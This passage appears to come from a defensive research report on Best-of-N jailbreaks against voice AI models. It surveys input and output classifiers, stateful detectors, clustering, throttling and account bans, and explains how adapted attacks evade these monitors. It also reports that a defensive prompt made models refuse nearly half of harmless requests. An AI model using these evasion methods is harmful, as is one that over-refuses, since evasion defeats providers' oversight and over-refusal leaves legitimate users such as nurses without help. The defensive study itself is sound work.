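| **Benign refusal rate** | 17.1% | 30.7% | 46.1% |

VoiceShield stopped nearly all the text jailbreaks, which contain conspicuous instructions to ignore safety rules, but it had little effect on Best-of-N. Part of the reason may be that the classifier was worse at recognising harmful requests in languages other than English, which were used in about 86% of the recordings in the speaking-style attack.

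Repeated attempts also make a classifier look less effective. Blocking half of the recordings at random halves p. If a request originally had a 30% chance per attempt, its chance of success within 20 attempts would fall only from 99.9% to 96%. VoiceShield may therefore have blocked a substantial share of recordings without greatly changing the final success rate.

The defensive prompt was much more effective against both versions of Best-of-N. Even so, 20 attempts with varied speaking styles succeeded slightly more often on the protected models than one plain request did on the unprotected ones. Twenty attempts is also far fewer than the 7,200 in the original experiment. More attempts can only raise the attack success rate, so 9.8% and 2.2% are minimum figures for a more persistent attacker.

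With this defence, the open models also refused nearly half of the harmless requests, compared with 17.1% without a defence. JailbreakBench chooses harmless requests on similar topics to the harmful ones, so most customers would probably encounter fewer refusals than this. The defence would most affect people with legitimate questions about sensitive subjects, such as a nurse asking about an overdose. A more capable model might follow the same instructions with fewer mistakes, but this experiment can't show that.

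### Classifiers against repeated attempts on text

*Defense Against the Dark Prompts* (Armstrong, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) tested a classifier against Best-of-N. A language model evaluated each typed prompt several times, checking for both dangerous content and signs of a jailbreak. The classifier blocked all the successful prompts from the original Best-of-N study and 99.8% of those from the paper's own replication.

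These prompts had succeeded against models without the evaluator. An attacker facing both the model and the evaluator would keep searching until a prompt got past them. If 1% of prompts got past the model and 0.2% of those also got past the evaluator, one attempt in 50,000 would succeed. Each success would cost about $775 at the GPT-Live prices calculated earlier. That would deter many attackers, but this rough estimate assumes that the evaluator is equally reliable on every request. Its mistakes could be concentrated on a few requests, and attacks using those would cost far less.

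Zhang and colleagues ran the search against defended models. With no defence, 100 randomly altered prompts per request succeeded for 62% to 92% of requests on three open text models. With SAGE, they succeeded for at most 3%. But when the researchers combined repeated sampling with a way of disguising the request, SAGE failed on 15% to 67% of requests, whereas a single disguised attempt succeeded less than 5% of the time. Resistance to Best-of-N alone is therefore weak evidence of resistance to Best-of-N combined with another method. Combining Best-of-N with spoken prefixes had already proved effective on Gemini 1.5.

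SAGE's weakness is that the same model assesses the request and answers it in a single reply. Its assessment can change between attempts even when the request doesn't, so an attacker can repeat the request until the model makes a mistake. Zhang and colleagues recommend a separate classifier that always gives the same verdict on the same input, but an attacker can still get a different verdict by changing the input. In one test on Llama 3.1 8B, adding random variation without changing the form of the request raised the number of requests that defeated a separate classifier from 13 to 57 out of 100.

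Random distortion of speech produces this kind of variation. A provider could reduce it by running the classifier on a transcript, since many different recordings would produce similar text. It could also check the model's reply, which has none of the noise or pitch changes the attacker added to the request. An output classifier should therefore be less sensitive to distortion than an input classifier, though the wording of replies still varies and some harmful answers may get through.

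### The origin of repeated-query detection

A Best-of-N attack sends thousands of versions of one request, so a provider might recognise the pattern even if each request looks harmless by itself. Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, developed this idea for image classifiers. Attackers were sending long series of nearly identical pictures, making small changes each time until the classifier mislabelled one. The researchers' detector stored a compact numerical summary of each image that an account submitted, and compared every new image with the most similar earlier ones. It flagged the account if

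$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\big\lVert E(x)-E(x_i)\big\rVert < \delta$$

where $E(x)$ is the summary of the new image, $x_1$ to $x_k$ are the $k$ most similar earlier images, and $\delta$ is a threshold. The researchers set the threshold so that the detector would flag about 0.1% of ordinary images. The provider would then cancel the account. They measured the strength of the defence by how many accounts an attacker would need, since each one costs something to open, such as a phone number or a payment card.

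*Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2020) compared images across all accounts instead of one account at a time. It converted each image into a short fingerprint that stays nearly the same when the image changes slightly. It caught most attacks within 2 to 6 images, although they needed thousands to succeed. It rejected suspicious images instead of closing accounts, and reduced the attacks' success rate to zero.

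Rejecting detected queries would be less effective against Best-of-N than against the image attacks. The image attacks build on the results of earlier queries, so they stall when the system stops answering, but each Best-of-N attempt has its own chance of success. Blacklight detected over 90% of the queries in most of the image attacks. If a detector rejected 90% of the attempts in a Best-of-N attack, 720 of 7,200 would still reach the model, which is the tenfold cut in the table above. Closing the account would stop the remaining attempts too.

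Later researchers found that these detectors were much weaker than they had appeared. Feng, Fawaz and colleagues (2023), in *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure*, tested adapted attacks on four detectors, including Blacklight and the original 2019 design. Against the best defence, the attacks' success rate rose from close to zero to almost 100%. The detectors are vulnerable because each rejection or ban gives the attacker some information about what they treat as similar. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) also reports attacks that evade Blacklight, and proposes checking whether the classifier's successive outputs are related as well as whether the images look alike.

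*Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) points out that comparing queries in pairs to detect attacks causes false alarms, because harmless queries sometimes resemble each other by chance. The same would happen with voice assistants, where many people ask about the weather in almost the same words.

### Matching distorted speech

Image detectors rely on attackers having to keep each picture close to the original. In a Best-of-N attack on a voice model, only the words have to remain intelligible. Changing the speed shifts each sound to a different time, changing the pitch moves its frequencies, and background music adds new sounds. Two versions of the same request can differ greatly when a program compares the recordings directly. Blacklight leaves speech to future work.

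*Towards the Universal Defense for Query-Based Audio Adversarial Attacks* (Guo, Sun and colleagues, 2023) describes a detector that uses audio fingerprints, which record the strongest frequencies in a recording and when they occur. The detector compared each recording sent to a speech recogniser with the previous 75. In tests of two attacks that altered speech, its detection rate averaged 83%. It ran once per 75 queries and the attacks took about 1,000 and 5,000 queries, so an attack it missed at first would almost certainly have triggered it soon afterwards.

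Added noise did little to hide the attacks. Moderate noise even improved detection for speech, probably because it filled the silences and left more sound to fingerprint. But the detection rate fell from 82% when unrelated recordings made up half of the detector's memory to 1.5% when they made up 60%. On a busy service with one shared memory, nearly all of the last 75 recordings would come from other customers, so a provider would need a separate memory for each account or a better way to find related recordings. Guo and colleagues tested only noise and unrelated recordings as countermeasures, so their results don't show whether fingerprints would still match after the changes in speed and pitch that Best-of-N uses.

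Comparing transcripts could avoid much of this problem, because distortions that leave the words intelligible should usually leave the transcript nearly unchanged. A cascade already produces a transcript, and the current OpenAI and Google voice services can return one. Transcription will sometimes fail on heavily distorted speech, but a detector can miss some attempts and still flag an account that has sent the same harmful request hundreds of times. Translation and rewording are harder to catch because they change the text itself, so a detector would have to compare meanings.

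### Grouping requests by meaning

The newest test of this approach, *Clustering-Based Stateful Defences Won't Prevent Iterative Jailbreaking* (Sabolić, Basani and colleagues, 2026), used text. In its two-layer defence, a classifier checked each prompt separately, while another program grouped prompts with similar meanings from all accounts. Once a group contained five different prompts, a second language model examined a sample and decided whether they looked like an attack. If so, the system blocked every later prompt in that group.

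The researchers tested three attacks on 35 requests, chosen mainly because they were hard to break. Best-of-N here added a new, independently written introduction to the same request on each attempt. PAIR used a language model to revise the introduction after each failure, and Boundary Point Jailbreaking used an evolutionary search.

| Attack | Maximum attempts per request | Classifier alone | Classifier and grouping |
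|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N | 4,800 | 60% | 11% |
| PAIR | 9,600 | 80% | 9% |
| Boundary Point Jailbreaking | 250,000 | 77% | 0% |

Success here means the defence allowed a prompt containing the harmful request. The researchers didn't send the prompts on to a model, which might have refused many of them, so these figures can't be compared with the attack success rates for GPT-4o or Gemini. The results do show that grouping can catch Best-of-N even though its attempts don't build on one another.

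The protection largely disappeared when the researchers adapted the attacks to the grouping system, with success rates as high as 100%. Rewriting the classifier's instructions helped against ordinary attacks, cutting the success rate of an improved version of PAIR from about 26% of requests to 0% without blocking more harmless prompts. An attack designed to defeat the grouping still succeeded 87% of the time.

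Distorted recordings of one sentence should be easier to group than these prompts, because their transcripts would be nearly identical. But the system ignores exact repeats when counting the prompts in a group, so it would count a hundred recordings with the same transcript as one. Counting repeats would take only a small change, but the system would then also have to examine many more groups of popular harmless questions.

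Grouping also raised the share of harmless prompts blocked to 3.5%, from 0.35% with the classifier alone. The figure could be higher in a real service, since the researchers had removed borderline prompts from their sample. An attacker can raise the figure further by getting the system to block groups that contain ordinary questions. In one test, 250 malicious prompts, or 0.1% of all traffic, caused the system to block a further 5.2% of harmless prompts.

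### Slowing and closing accounts

A provider can also throttle requests, restricting how quickly a customer can send them, without having to identify an attack. Throttling reduces the number of attempts per hour but not the total a patient attacker can eventually make. The old daily cap on OpenAI's lowest paid tier, for example, would have stretched 7,200 attempts over about a week. That delay gives the provider more time to detect the attack, and possibly to update the model before the attack succeeds.

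Closing an account reduces the total number of attempts if the attacker can't easily continue elsewhere. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) found that ordinary monitors did well when all the evidence of misuse appeared in one session, but poorly when attackers spread it across many accounts. The paper's system therefore groups related activity from different accounts as it happens, and Sabolić and colleagues based their main defence on this system. The attack that Brown and colleagues studied splits a harmful task into pieces, whereas Best-of-N repeats the whole request, which should make the accounts easier to link.

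### What OpenAI and Google say they do

According to OpenAI's system card for GPT-Live, the service checks both sides of the conversation and can interrupt an answer or end the call. Interrupting lowers the chance that an attempt yields anything useful, and ending the call forces the attacker to start a new session.

Sabolić and colleagues describe a monitor that Google has developed for Gemini, in addition to its optional safety filter. The monitor runs a low-compute check on the model's internal state during every exchange, then passes suspicious exchanges to a language model for closer examination. Their description covers Gemini in general, not its voice service in particular.

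These descriptions don't show how well the safeguards work against repeated attempts. If an input check and an output check each stopped 90% of otherwise successful attempts, and their misses were independent, together they would cut p by a factor of 100. If both missed the same attempts, the second check could add little. To measure the combined benefit, a tester would need to run the same Best-of-N attack with each safeguard on and off.

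### Delay, privacy and outside testing

In live speech, any check that must finish before the model answers adds to the wait. In tests by Feng and colleagues, VoiceShield took 0.136 seconds per recording. This is short compared with the two to five seconds the open models took to reply, but it would be a larger share of the wait on a faster service. VoiceShield could also save time, because it returned a fixed refusal without running the model. For requests that every model rejected, the average wait fell from about 2.1 seconds to 1.3.

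Checking the model's answer without adding a delay is harder. A text service can hold back its answer until the check is finished, but a voice assistant normally starts speaking before its answer is complete. The provider can either delay the speech or interrupt it after the user may have heard something harmful. Comparing requests across accounts can take longer still. Brown and colleagues kept the delay low for most users of their monitor, but not for the slowest 1% of requests.

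A small error rate can also become a frequent annoyance in conversation. If a system wrongly blocked 3.5% of harmless turns at random, about half of all 20-turn conversations would have at least one mistake. At 0.35%, only about 7% would. In practice, the mistakes would probably cluster around certain topics, so some users would rarely notice a problem while others would find the assistant almost unusable for their subject.

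To detect repetition, a provider must keep some record of earlier requests. Chen, Carlini and Wagner warned in 2019 that storing queries for longer than necessary creates privacy risks. Voice recordings are especially sensitive because they can identify the speaker. A provider could delete the audio and keep only a transcript, a fingerprint or a numerical summary of its meaning. A transcript still contains everything the person said. Fingerprints and summaries reveal less to someone reading the records, but give investigators less evidence for checking whether a suspension was justified.

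Account enforcement can stop legitimate testers as well as attackers, because a Best-of-N safety test produces the same pattern of requests that detectors are built to flag. A provider could exempt approved researchers, but a test from an exempt account would measure only the model and its other safeguards. To measure the whole defence, some testers would also need permission to attack from ordinary accounts with detection on. They would then report how many attempts they made before the provider stopped them.
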